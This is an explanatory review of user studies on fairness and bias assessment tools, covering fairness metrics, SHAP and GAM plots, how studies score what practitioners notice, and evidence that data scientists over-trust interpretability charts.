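# How people use fairness and bias assessment tools: what user studies show about what they notice, how fast they read explanations, and which criteria they apply

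## What fairness assessment tools show and how studies measure their users

A fairness assessment tool is software that computes or displays information meant to help people judge whether a machine-learning model treats some people unfairly. Such a model learns from past records, such as which loans were repaid or which employees were promoted, and may repeat any discrimination those records reflect. The tools' users are usually practitioners, who build, test or deploy models at work. A few newer tools are for people without technical training, including hiring staff and job seekers.

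Mim (2025), in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering*, counted 62 open-source fairness repositories, of which only 20 had active maintainers. One toolkit, IBM's AI Fairness 360, offers more than 70 fairness metrics, which are numbers that compare how a model treats groups or similar individuals. Law, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias*, describe how the tools differ in how much of the judging they automate. AI Fairness 360 is a programming library without a graphical interface. The What-If Tool computes measures for each demographic group but flags none of them as a problem. Aequitas prints every measure and colours the suspicious ones red, while Themis generates test cases and lists those that point to discrimination.

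A person still has to read the output of any of these tools and decide what it means. Researchers have therefore run experiments that record what practitioners, and sometimes lay people, notice when they use a tool, how long they take, how often they are right and what reasons they give.

### Group metrics and a worked example

Suppose a model approves or refuses applicants, and later records show which of them were qualified. Qualified applicants are true positives if the model approves them and false negatives if it refuses them. Unqualified applicants are false positives if it approves them and true negatives if it refuses them. The selection rate is the share of a group that the model approves; *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) calls it the overall positive rate, and Law and colleagues call it the classification rate. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people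 whom the model approves, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it approves.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply. The model approves 40 of the 50 qualified men and 10 of the 50 unqualified men. It approves 24 of the 30 qualified women and 14 of the 70 unqualified women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and approved | 40 | 24 |
| Qualified and refused | 10 | 6 |
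| Unqualified and approved | 10 | 14 |
| Unqualified and refused | 40 | 56 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |

The model treats men and women alike in accuracy, true positive rate and false positive rate, but it selects women at a lower rate. The gap is 12 percentage points, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.76.

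Each of these comparisons has a name. Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires the decision to be independent of group membership, so selection rates must be equal: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), where Ŷ = 1 means approval and A is the group. The model does not meet this criterion. Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The model meets this criterion exactly. Equal opportunity is a weaker form that requires only equal true positive rates, so that qualified people have the same chance of approval in either group. Disparate impact, as fairness toolkits use the term, is the selection rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the advantaged group. The model's ratio is 0.76, which is below the commonly used threshold of 0.8.

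A developer might raise the ratio to 0.8 by approving two more women, which lifts the women's selection rate to 40%. If the two are qualified, the women's true positive rate rises to 26 in 30, or 87%. If they are unqualified, the women's false positive rate rises to 16 in 70, or 23%. Either way, the model no longer satisfies equalized odds. A model that made no errors would have an even lower ratio, 0.6, because it would approve 50 men and 30 women. Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity for this reason, since it rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in the outcome. Following earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others, they add that a model can satisfy parity and still be plainly unfair. For example, a bank could equalize selection rates by approving the 50 qualified men and 50 women picked at random.

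The reason to look at selection rates anyway is that the labels may be wrong. Equalized odds relies on the "qualified" label being accurate. If the label came from past performance reviews, and the reviewers marked women down, then the figure of 30 qualified women is partly a product of bias, and equal error rates will preserve that bias. Selection rates don't use the label, so they avoid this problem.

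The same table shows that the model also fails predictive parity, another common metric. Of the 50 approved men, 40 (80%) are qualified, compared with 24 of the 38 approved women (63%), so an approval is weaker evidence of qualification for a woman than for a man. A lender worried about defaults may care most about this difference, while a rejected applicant may hardly care about it. Somebody has to decide which comparison matters for the decision at hand, and a researcher who scores participants against one metric has already made that choice for them.

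### The 0.8 threshold

The figure of 0.8 comes from US employment law. Under guidelines from 1978, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) generally regards a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Smaller differences may still count as adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant, while larger ones may not if they are based on small numbers and are not statistically significant.

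The worked example falls into that gap. A standard test of 50 approvals against 38, in groups of 100, gives a p-value of about 0.09, above the customary limit of 0.05. Two practitioners with this data could start from different results, depending on their tool. A tool with a 0.8 cut-off would flag the model, but one that flags only statistically significant differences, as the prototypes of Law and colleagues did, would not flag the difference in selection rates.

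Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticize the field for turning the four-fifths rule, one part of discrimination law, into a metric called "disparate impact" and building it into popular toolkits without the legal context that qualified the rule. The rule's legal basis may also change. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines on employee selection, with final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review.

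Tools can report different values for the same metric because they use different baselines. FairAware, a hiring dashboard that Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, computes statistical parity by comparing a group's selection rate with the average rate. In the example, the average is 44%, so the women are 6 points below it. Law and colleagues compare each group with everyone outside it, so by their measure the women are 12 points below.

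### Fairness between individuals

All the metrics so far compare groups. Individual fairness means that similar people receive similar treatment. FairAware measures this with a consistency metric, which finds the other candidates whose features are most similar to each candidate's and computes the fraction of them who received the same recommendation. Somebody must decide which differences between applicants matter, and Hardt and colleagues note that a suitable measure of similarity can be hard to come up with.

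*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. FairAware applies this idea in a flip test, which changes a candidate's recorded gender from female to male, checks whether the recommendation would change, and reports the proportion of candidates for whom it would.

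The simplest flip test changes one column of the data, such as gender, and holds the others fixed. But if a woman had been a man, her employment gaps or occupation might also have been different. A model that ignores the gender column but penalises employment gaps will therefore pass this test. A fuller test changes those features as well, which requires assumptions about what depends on gender and how. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that applying the definition requires first choosing which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the actual world. A participant who reads "3% of recommendations would flip" is not shown those choices.

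### What appears on the screen

The most common display is the metric dashboard, a page that shows numbers or bars for each group. These pages can quickly become crowded. For a model that sorts employees into three performance classes, Law and colleagues computed ten measures per group: accuracy, plus the selection, true positive and false positive rates for each class. An auditor who splits employees by gender and ethnicity into ten groups would see a hundred numbers. Some dashboards combine their metrics to shorten the page. FairAware rescales its four metrics to a common scale and adds them, with weights that the user sets, into one fairness score. This makes the page easier to scan, but two groups can get the same score for different reasons.

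Whatever their layout, dashboards also cannot show differences that their metrics do not capture. Hardt and colleagues call metrics such as demographic parity and equalized odds "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint statistics of the prediction, the true outcome and the group. They prove that situations that differ in their underlying causes, and possibly in how fair they are, can produce identical statistics. To tell such situations apart, a person needs information about how the model reaches its outputs or how the features relate to one another.

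Explanations show why a model gave an output. The most familiar kind is feature attribution, which assigns each input feature a share of the output. The two such methods that recur in user studies are SHAP and LIME. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) describe both in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It starts from a base value, typically the model's average prediction, and gives each feature a positive or negative share so that the base value and the shares add up to the prediction. For one loan applicant, a base value of 0.40, plus 0.20 for education, plus 0.10 for hours worked, minus 0.15 for sex, might give a predicted probability of 0.55.

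LIME generates many slightly altered copies of the applicant, records what the model predicts for each copy, and fits a linear regression to the results. The regression's weights are the explanation. The regression approximates the model near that applicant and may describe it badly elsewhere.

In a SHAP or LIME chart, a bar labeled "sex: −0.15" is a direct clue to bias. The absence of such a bar is much weaker evidence that the model is unbiased, since other features can stand in for sex. Hardt and colleagues use the term "redundant encodings" for features from which a model can recover a protected attribute. Because such features exist, they reject the idea that a model becomes fair by ignoring race or sex. A reader has to know already that occupation or a career break may carry information about gender, because the chart does not show this.

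Other explanations use individual cases. A tool can show people similar to the applicant and the decisions they received, so that the reader can compare them. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have altered the outcome, such as working five more hours a week. A ceteris-paribus profile draws one graph per feature, showing how the prediction changes when only that feature varies. Anchors, a related tool, gives a rule listing a few conditions under which the model will almost always return the same answer.

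Finally, a causal graph draws the features as nodes and joins them with arrows, so a reader can follow a path from gender through work experience to the recommendation. Unlike attribution charts, it can help the reader see which features may be standing in for a protected one. The arrows need as much caution as the flip test, because the thickness of an edge in FairAware's graph shows the strength of a correlation, and a correlation between two features does not by itself establish that one influences the other.

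### How studies score noticing and understanding

Researchers comparing displays can show each participant all of them or only one. Law and colleagues had 16 model builders each use two prototypes. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in skill, which matters in such a small sample, but what someone learns with the first display carries over to the second. The team therefore alternated the order and prepared two different sets of data. Kaufman and colleagues instead gave each participant one version of their survey and recruited 75 people per version, which avoids the carry-over but requires hundreds of participants.

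Researchers then have to record what participants notice. Law and colleagues put a bookmark button beside every measure and asked participants to click on those that warranted further investigation. Verheyden and colleagues had people type the name of the group that suffered the most bias. A click takes almost no effort, so it may record mild curiosity, while a typed answer requires the right vocabulary. Some of the FairAware participants wrote "gender" where the answer was a group, such as women, and may well have seen the bias even though they didn't name the group.

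To judge whether a participant was right, researchers need a ground truth, the answer they treat as correct. They can get one by planting the bias themselves. Verheyden and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial candidate records and built in biases of age, gender and language fluency that their interviews with hiring staff had suggested. Researchers can also use real data with a known problem. Kaufman and colleagues trained a loan model on US census records, in a set-up where 31% of men but only 11% of women received the loan, and treated sex as the discriminatory factor. Real data make a study more realistic but harder to score, because they can contain biases that the researchers did not have in mind. A participant who correctly identifies one of those biases is marked wrong.

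Law and colleagues counted how many of the participants' choices the detection algorithm had also flagged, which measures agreement with the algorithm rather than detection accuracy. Participants gave sensible reasons for choosing measures the algorithm had not flagged, so disagreeing with it was not evidence of error.

When a ground truth exists, a study has to count false alarms as well as misses, because someone who flags every number on a dashboard will catch every planted bias without telling biased numbers from fair ones. Some studies combine both kinds of mistake into a single figure, the F-score.

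Studies score measured understanding separately, using questions with right answers. Kaufman and colleagues asked whether the model would approve a given person's loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which factors pushed the model towards yes or no. Verheyden and colleagues sort such questions by depth. Fact questions test whether someone remembers a term, simulation questions require predicting what the system would do in a new situation, and articulation questions require an explanation in the person's own words. Multiple-choice questions can inflate scores because people can recognise a correct answer they could not have produced, and guessing among four options gets about a quarter right. The FairAware team therefore made most of its items open-ended and added "I don't know" to the rest.

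Asking people how well they understood is easier than testing them, but perceived understanding is a poor substitute for measured understanding. In surveys by Kaufman and colleagues, the two had a correlation of 0.33, so each accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the other. Measured understanding also doesn't guarantee that someone will detect a problem, and detecting one doesn't guarantee understanding. Someone can define equalized odds correctly but overlook the group for which it is violated, or point to the lowest bar on a chart without knowing what the bar measures.

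### What time can and cannot show

The simplest measure of time is completion time, which requires researchers to define when a task starts and ends. Law and colleagues started timing when a participant selected gender and ethnicity as the attributes to examine, and stopped when the participant told the experimenter that they had finished. This excludes the tutorial and the practice round, and includes any time the participant spent hesitating over whether to stop.

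Time per display is a narrower measure, covering how long someone spends on one chart or explanation before answering. Dwell time is narrower still and comes from software logs that record how long a page or panel stays open, often along with clicks and mouse movements. Logs are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Verheyden and colleagues point out that hovering over a help text produces the same log entry whether the person may be curious or lost. A page can also stay open while nobody reads it, since people in online studies switch windows or answer the door. The FairAware team tracked departures from the page and quick returns, partly as a rough sign that a participant was consulting a chatbot.

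Task times are usually skewed. Nobody can finish in less than zero minutes, but a few people take very long and pull the average up. If four participants need 2, 4, 8 and 32 minutes, their mean is 11.5 minutes, longer than three of them took. Analysts therefore often take logarithms of the times before they compare groups, as Law and colleagues did. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 2 to 4 minutes is as large as the step from 4 to 8. Averaging the four times on that scale and converting back gives 6.7 minutes, which better describes the typical participant. A difference between two average logarithms corresponds to a ratio of times, so analysts report that one group was "a fifth faster" instead of "two minutes faster".

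A time cap distorts recorded times differently. Law and colleagues allowed at most ten minutes per prototype, understandably, since pilot participants who could audit any groups they liked had taken more than two hours. With this cap, a person who needed fifteen minutes and a person who needed thirty are both recorded as taking ten. If one tool is slower than another, the cap cuts off more of its long times and makes the difference between the tools look smaller than it is. Taking logarithms does not correct this. A cap may also lead people to skip panels that take an extra click to open, because they know that time is short.

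Thinking aloud also interferes with timing. In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking while they work, which reveals hesitations and half-formed suspicions that click logs miss. But talking takes time, especially for people with more to say, and it may make participants more careful than they would be alone. Law and colleagues considered the method but decided against it because it could interfere with completion time. They asked for reasons at the end of each session instead, so they relied on what participants remembered of up to ten minutes' work.

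Even when time is measured cleanly, it means little without a measure of accuracy. A participant who finishes in three minutes may have found the display clear, or may have stopped at the first red number. In the FairAware study, time on task was the only significant predictor of naming the right group. Forcing people to slow down would not necessarily help, since those who took longer may have cared more, but the finding makes it risky to treat a shorter time as an improvement in itself. A claim that one tool is faster needs evidence that its users found at least as many problems and made no more false accusations of bias.

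### From stated reasons to criteria

A criterion is the reason a participant gives for flagging a result, or for calling a model fair or unfair. Participants give these reasons in speech or free text, and researchers code them into categories they can count. Law and colleagues transcribed what participants said and used open coding, drawing up the categories as they read. For example, one participant said that wrongly rating an employee as below standard would be especially "harmful", which they coded under the consequences of bias. They coded other remarks under extreme values or limited training data. Researchers can instead start from a prepared list, such as the standard fairness metrics, and assign each remark to an entry. This makes studies easier to compare but can miss reasons that nobody anticipated. Verheyden and colleagues combined the two approaches.

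Categories of this kind depend on the coder. "The model should treat equally good applicants the same" could go under individual fairness or under equal opportunity, and a tired coder may choose differently on Friday than on Monday. The usual check is to have two people code the same answers independently and compare. Raw agreement flatters them, because two coders who both use one category most of the time will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

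κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of answers on which the coders agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each category. Suppose two coders sort 100 answers into "error rates" and "anything else", agree on 80, and each use the first category 70 times. By chance, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58% of the answers. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.52, well below the raw agreement of 0.80. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Where the codes form a scale, such as marks for an open-ended answer, a weighted version of kappa counts small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

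Having two researchers code every free-text answer is slow, so teams often double-code only a sample. In the FairAware study, two researchers coded a tenth of the answers and reached a kappa of 0.871, then one of them coded the rest. With 70 participants and eight open questions, a tenth is about 56 answers, which is enough to test agreement on common categories but gives little evidence about rare ones. A high kappa shows only that the coders interpreted the answers similarly. To examine whether the stated reasons influenced participants' choices, a study can compare each person's reasons with the choices they made on screen.

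## Data scientists reading feature-importance plots

Practitioners may check a model for bias with the same feature charts they use for general debugging. Two studies led by Harmanpreet Kaur tested how well practitioners use these charts. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) observed 11 data scientists working with SHAP or an alternative tool, then surveyed 197. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) ran a controlled experiment with 119 practitioners to find out why people use such tools badly. Both studies tested general model problems, such as missing values filled in wrongly, and neither asked participants to decide whether a model treated a group unfairly.

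### The two tools

SHAP divides each prediction of a finished model among its input features. A generalized additive model (GAM) needs no separate explainer, because its structure is simple enough to read directly. It applies one function to each feature and adds up the results:

score = β₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(education) + f₃(hours worked) + …

Each function can be an irregular curve, but it depends on a single feature, so a tool can draw it as one graph. The graph shows part of the model, whereas a SHAP chart is a separate description of a model. Kaur and colleagues used the GAMs in InterpretML, an open-source package, and applied SHAP to LightGBM, a model built from many decision trees. The two models had similar accuracy on test data, at 90.7% and 90.4%.

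Both packages offer a bar chart that ranks the features by overall importance, a graph for each feature, and a breakdown of any single prediction. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) calls the overall ranking "makeshift". The packages calculate it by averaging how much each feature changes each person's score in the training data, ignoring whether the change is up or down. Suppose that sex adds 0.15 to every man's score and subtracts 0.15 from every woman's. The bar for sex will show 0.15, but not that men gain and women lose. If another feature subtracts 0.40 from the scores of 5% of people and doesn't affect anyone else's, its bar will show 0.02 and probably sit near the bottom of the chart.

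### Six problems in a census dataset

The team interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work, then built those problems into a task. The task used the Adult Income dataset, from the 1994 US census, and a model predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each of the 11 participants received a printed tutorial and a notebook with the data, the model and one tool, either the GAM (six participants) or SHAP (five). After exploring freely, they answered ten questions, six of which pointed towards the problems. The scoring was generous, since any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing counted as noticing.

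| Problem | How it appeared in the task | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age replaced with 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Changes over time | Question whether the 1994 model would work on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." as separate kinds of employer | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded twice, in words and as a number | 3 of 11 |
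| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours cut into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Too few cases for debugging | Request to improve the model from 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

The average participant noticed about two and a half of the six problems. The two noticed most often were tied to questions that would make most data scientists hesitate, such as whether a model from 1994 still works. The other four were in the data, and participants had to find them in the plots. The 11 participants noticed these four problems 11 times out of a possible 44. Even so, they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

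The age problem shows how a data error can look like a real pattern. Only high earners had their ages overwritten, so a recorded age of 38 became evidence of a high income. A hypothetical dataset might have 2,000 high earners and 200 people who really are 38, of whom 60 earn a high income. Recording 200 of the high earners as 38 would raise the share of high earners at that age from 30% to about 65%. The model learns this pattern, and the age graph shows a sharp spike at 38.

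Some participants saw the spike and explained it away. One GAM user said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user compared average incomes in the data, found that they agreed with the plot, and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. This comparison could not have exposed the problem because it used the same altered ages as the model. The paper's counts show that most people missed the other hidden problems, but it quotes no similar explanations for them.

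### What over-trust and misuse mean

Kaur and colleagues take two terms from earlier research on automation, "misuse" for relying on a tool too heavily and "disuse" for relying on it too little. They attribute misuse to over-trust, meaning that participants took the plots at face value instead of using them to investigate the data or the model. Participants often trusted the tools for reasons unrelated to what the plots showed. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another admitted to not fully understanding SHAP values but assumed that a popular tool displayed them for a reason.

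Two of the 11 were more critical of the tools. One complained that the GAM plots came with no interpretation. The other could not work out how SHAP calculated its scores, wanted to recheck every answer, and eventually doubted whether it should be called an interpretability tool. This participant also noticed that the plots used different axis ranges. Many others missed this and so misjudged how much each feature contributed.

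Over-trust here describes the group's behaviour. Their average score on a standard trust questionnaire barely changed, from 3.7 before they used the tools to 3.9 afterwards.

### The survey and its altered plots

The survey used the same data, models and tools, but participants saw fixed images instead of exploring for themselves. The team randomly assigned 49 of the 197 participants to normal GAM plots, 51 to altered GAM plots, 51 to normal SHAP plots and 46 to altered SHAP plots. The altered overall rankings and single-prediction charts had feature names in the wrong places, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important.

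GAM users answered more of the four multiple-choice questions correctly than SHAP users, felt more confident that they understood the plots, and reported less mental effort. Altering the plots did not change these results. This is unsurprising for accuracy, because the correct answer to a question such as "which is the third most important feature?" was whatever the plot showed.

Participants were as confident that the altered explanations were reasonable as they were about the normal ones, although the alteration should have affected this judgment. They were less confident that the underlying model was reasonable, and this drop was larger among GAM users. Willingness to deploy the model was similar in all four groups. Overall, 18.3% gave low deployment ratings and 14.2% were neutral, so about two-thirds leaned towards deployment. Few participants mentioned suspicion in their written answers.

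The survey also asked what each plot's axes represented. One axis always showed an importance score, labeled "Score" in the GAM plots and "Shap value" in the SHAP plots. A description counted as superficial if it only repeated that label.

| Description of the score axis | Single prediction | One feature | Overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
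| Superficial | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Wrong | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

Many of those who were wrong mistook the scores for the model's predictions or for the true outcomes in the data. This mistake is easy to make but serious, since a bar of 0.2 for education does not mean a 20% chance of a high income. The multiple-choice questions mostly tested whether participants could pick out the longest bar, which they could do without knowing what its length measures.

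People who had used machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and gave lower deployment ratings. Kaur and colleagues suggest that experience makes people more critical, but they had not planned these analyses in advance and the links are modest. Experience correlated at −0.17 with confidence in the explanations and −0.27 with confidence in the models, which corresponds to about 3% and 7% of the variation. Some participants did not fit the pattern. One with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no warning signs in the altered plots.

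### Bounded rationality as an explanation

The 2024 experiment tested whether bounded rationality could explain this behaviour. This idea, from the economist Herbert Simon, holds that people decide with limited information and mental capacity, so they often "satisfice", or settle for the first option that seems good enough. Kaur and colleagues predicted that ready-made plots would encourage satisficing, so that practitioners would spend less time and effort and give plausible answers rather than accurate ones. They expected interactive tools to hold people's attention for longer and make them more accurate.

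They randomly assigned the 119 practitioners to five groups. The control group had an ordinary notebook with no ready-made explanations, though its hints included some code and a link to an explanation package. Two groups had fixed GAM or SHAP plots. The last two had interactive tools: Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard, built on the same GAM, and Google's What-If Tool, which used the same LightGBM model and SHAP scores. Everyone used the census data, again with the false ages and duplicated education feature, and answered five multiple-choice questions.

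| | Control | GAM plots | SHAP plots | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 24 | 25 | 22 | 23 |
| Mean time (minutes) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Hints used (of 5) | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Correct answers | 59% | 44% | 42% | 41% | 42% |

The paper summarizes the results for the fixed plots as five times less time and 17% lower accuracy. The accuracy gap was up to 17 percentage points, or less than one question in five. The time difference is harder to interpret because people in the control group spent some of their extra time finding or writing the code they needed to see most plots. Their times also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 minutes. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that it was difficult to record time in a way that captured exploration before each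 answer.

The four groups with tools scored between 41% and 44% on accuracy, barely above the 40% expected from guessing. Two of each question's five options were correct, one plainly accurate and one both accurate and easy to reach by a common rule of thumb. Three of the five were "plausible" in the study's terms, so guessing would produce plausible answers 60% of the time. The groups with tools chose plausible answers between 55% and 65% of the time, against 39% in the control group. The experiment gives good evidence that people did worse with the tools, but these totals can't be used to tell satisficing from guessing. The written comments are stronger evidence of satisficing, because people with fixed plots said they understood everything very quickly and found that it matched common sense.

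Users of the two interactive tools were no more accurate than people with fixed plots and spent no more time, but they reported more effort and needed more hints. They also gave the tools low usability ratings. One described the What-If Tool's interface as "extremely burdensome to navigate", with too many colours, words and toggles, and an Explanation Dashboard user complained that one small change took too many clicks. Some participants couldn't connect the information on different screens, and instead used the tools to confirm what they already believed. Kaur and colleagues call this "surviving", meaning that people put in considerable effort but still take shortcuts because the interface tires them. The researchers think the control group did better because writing code and reading documentation kept people involved without overwhelming them.

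In this study, experience did not predict whether people settled for a good-enough answer, although those who had spent more hours using such tools were slightly less likely to choose the wrong answer that looked most obvious on the plot. People who scored higher tended to be less confident in their answers, more likely to think the data contained errors, and less willing to see the data and model used in practice.

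### What carries over to judging bias

The finding about misread axes applies most directly to bias assessment, because someone who checks a SHAP chart for bias sees the same scores on the same axis and also needs to know what they measure.

A few participants in the 2020 survey also commented on bias. One, who had normal SHAP plots, saw little sign of ethnic or gender bias in the model, apparently because ethnicity and gender ranked low, although other features can stand in for them. Another, who had altered plots, listed being white among the signs of a high income and thought this made sense. A third questioned whether a lender should approve married people and refuse single ones. Some participants expected the tools to check automatically for societal bias, which neither tool could do. Practitioners do make such misreadings, but the survey did not measure how common they are.

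Nobody in these studies had to find an unfair model, so the low detection rates for false ages and duplicate categories do not measure how often practitioners miss discrimination. Practitioners might do better with an obvious case, because an auditor knows in advance to look for a bar labeled "sex", while a data scientist has no similar cue to check age 38. They might do as badly or worse when the model discriminates through an ordinary-looking feature such as marital status. The What-If Tool has a tab for performance and fairness, but none of the five questions in the 2024 experiment was about how the model treated different groups. The result for interactive tools is therefore weak evidence about whether that tab works.

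### Objections and replies

Data scientists usually know where their data came from, but the 11 participants in the 2020 inquiry rated their familiarity with the census dataset at only 2 out of 7. Someone who knew the data might have recognised the spike at 38 immediately. Kaur and colleagues defend their choice of dataset by arguing that income is an everyday subject and people already have expectations about it. In the 2020 survey, familiarity with the dataset did not significantly predict how accurately people read the plots, though reading a plot is easier than noticing an error in it.

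In a 2021 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, Baghele repeated the inquiry with ten data scientists and credit data, in collaboration with the bank ING. Baghele worried that the census data was so widely used that participants might recognise the alterations from memory without needing the plots. Even with data closer to their own field, participants had trouble understanding the plots and relied on intuition. They also became suspicious of the explanations, the data and the model, which is better than taking them at face value.

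The sessions were also short, and participants used an assigned tool once, for a task with no consequences. People who use SHAP every week may read it differently. Kaur, Nori and colleagues acknowledge that longer studies might find different patterns. Later researchers add that an easier task or pay tied to performance could change the results, and cite a maze-solving experiment in which Vasconcelos and colleagues reduced over-reliance with such changes.

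Newer evidence gives this objection some weight. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists using SHAP on Titanic passenger records, in sessions that averaged 68 minutes. Novices at first misread the more complex plots but improved during the session while thinking aloud. They answered 81% of ten questions correctly, compared with 74% for the experts, and both groups were about equally confident. The novices treated SHAP's output as the truth, while the experts often ignored it and wrote their own code. Several experts blamed SHAP for faults in the data or the model. These scores are far above those of 2024, but the questions and data were different, and a researcher was present throughout. Still, they suggest that practitioners can learn more from SHAP plots than the near-guessing scores of 2024 implied.

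The last objection concerns where the participants and researchers worked. All 11 participants in the 2020 inquiry worked for one large technology company, where habits and training may be unusual. Five of the paper's six authors worked at Microsoft Research, which also developed InterpretML's GAM algorithm, according to Microsoft's page for *Interpreting Interpretability*. That algorithm outperformed SHAP in the survey. The paper does not list either point as a limitation, but parts of the design address them. The team recruited for the survey on social media as well as inside the company, registered its main comparisons before analysing the data, and reported misuse of both tools. The 2024 experiment came from two universities and recruited through public forums and mailing lists. It again found poor results with both kinds of plot, but no significant difference in accuracy between them.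 The evidence that people over-trust tools in general is therefore stronger than the evidence for preferring GAMs to SHAP.

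## Model builders reviewing a short list of suspected biases or a full report with highlights

The data scientists in Kaur's studies had to spot suspicious patterns in the plots without help. Some fairness tools test a model's results and flag measures that may indicate bias. The user then decides which flags deserve attention and whether the tool has missed anything. Law and colleagues had 16 model builders do this with two displays, a short list of the flagged measures and a full report that highlighted them. Participants selected about the same number of flagged measures with both displays, but far fewer unflagged ones with the short list.

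### What practitioners wanted from a detection tool

In a companion study, *Designing Tools for Semi-Automated Detection of Machine Learning Biases*, Law, Du and colleagues (2020) interviewed 11 model builders at a large technology company, most of whom worked on advertising, marketing or computer vision. Ten thought automatic detection of group biases would be a useful addition to their work. Some said they could not foresee which biases to look for, and two said they relied on hunches and spot checks. One wanted a tool to measure the bias in every case and sort the results. Another thought a person would still have to judge whether a pattern was a bias, because that depends on the domain.

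Nine of the 11 also wanted the tool to trace biases to their causes in the training data. Six said this would help them fix the model, and two said it would help them explain its failures to other people.

Seven interviewees described models that worked less well for some customers, such as hobbyists, than for others, such as professionals. Only four described fairness problems. Five had trouble finding out which group each person belonged to, and no tool can compare groups without that information. One had tried two suppliers of demographic data and found much of it wrong.

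The researchers suggested that a tool could filter out statistically insignificant differences so that users would have fewer to review. Their lab study shows that such filtering may have drawbacks.

### How the tool flags a measure

In the lab study, models at two fictitious companies rated employees as Below (below requirements), Meets (meeting requirements) or Above (exceptional). For each group defined by gender and ethnicity, the tool compared the group's ten performance measures with those of everyone outside it and flagged any difference with a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance if the true rates were equal.

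In one example from Law and colleagues, the model recognised 85% of the exceptional employees who were not Hispanic men, but none of the exceptional Hispanic men. The tool flagged the measure because the p-value was 0.035. With a gap this wide, a p-value this close to the limit means that the test data contained very few exceptional Hispanic men, probably only one or two, so the flag rests on very little evidence.

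In large groups, by contrast, a test can flag differences that hardly matter. *FairTest* (2015) describes a bias-testing tool that Law and colleagues cite as a precedent for using p-values. One of its examples is a simulated online shop that charged a higher price to about 6.1% of lower-income customers and 5.7% of higher-income customers. Because the data covered almost half a million people, this small gap had a p-value of about 0.0000000003.

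### Flags that chance alone would produce

A measure with no real difference behind it still has about a 5% chance of receiving a flag. With ten measures per group, a model that treated everyone alike would produce an average of half a false flag per group:

expected false flags = 0.05 × 10 × number of groups

On average, eight groups would produce four false flags, and ten groups would produce five. A group's classification rates for the three classes must add up to 100%, so the measures are not independent, but this does not change the average. If the measures were independent, the chance of at least one false flag among 100 of them would be over 99%.

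Each participant reviewed two reports with 12 flags each. If a report covered ten groups, chance alone could account for about five of the 12 flags, but the other seven would not necessarily be real biases. Law and colleagues generated 300 datasets and chose two that each produced 12 flags, so the number of flags partly reflects their choice.

Tools can correct for the number of tests. *FairTest* uses the Holm–Bonferroni method, which sets the strictest limit for the smallest p-value and loosens it slightly for each one after that. With 100 measures, the smallest p-value must be below 0.0005, the next below about 0.000505, and so on until one fails. This correction would almost certainly remove the flag for exceptional Hispanic men, which has a p-value of 0.035, along with many flags for real biases in small groups.

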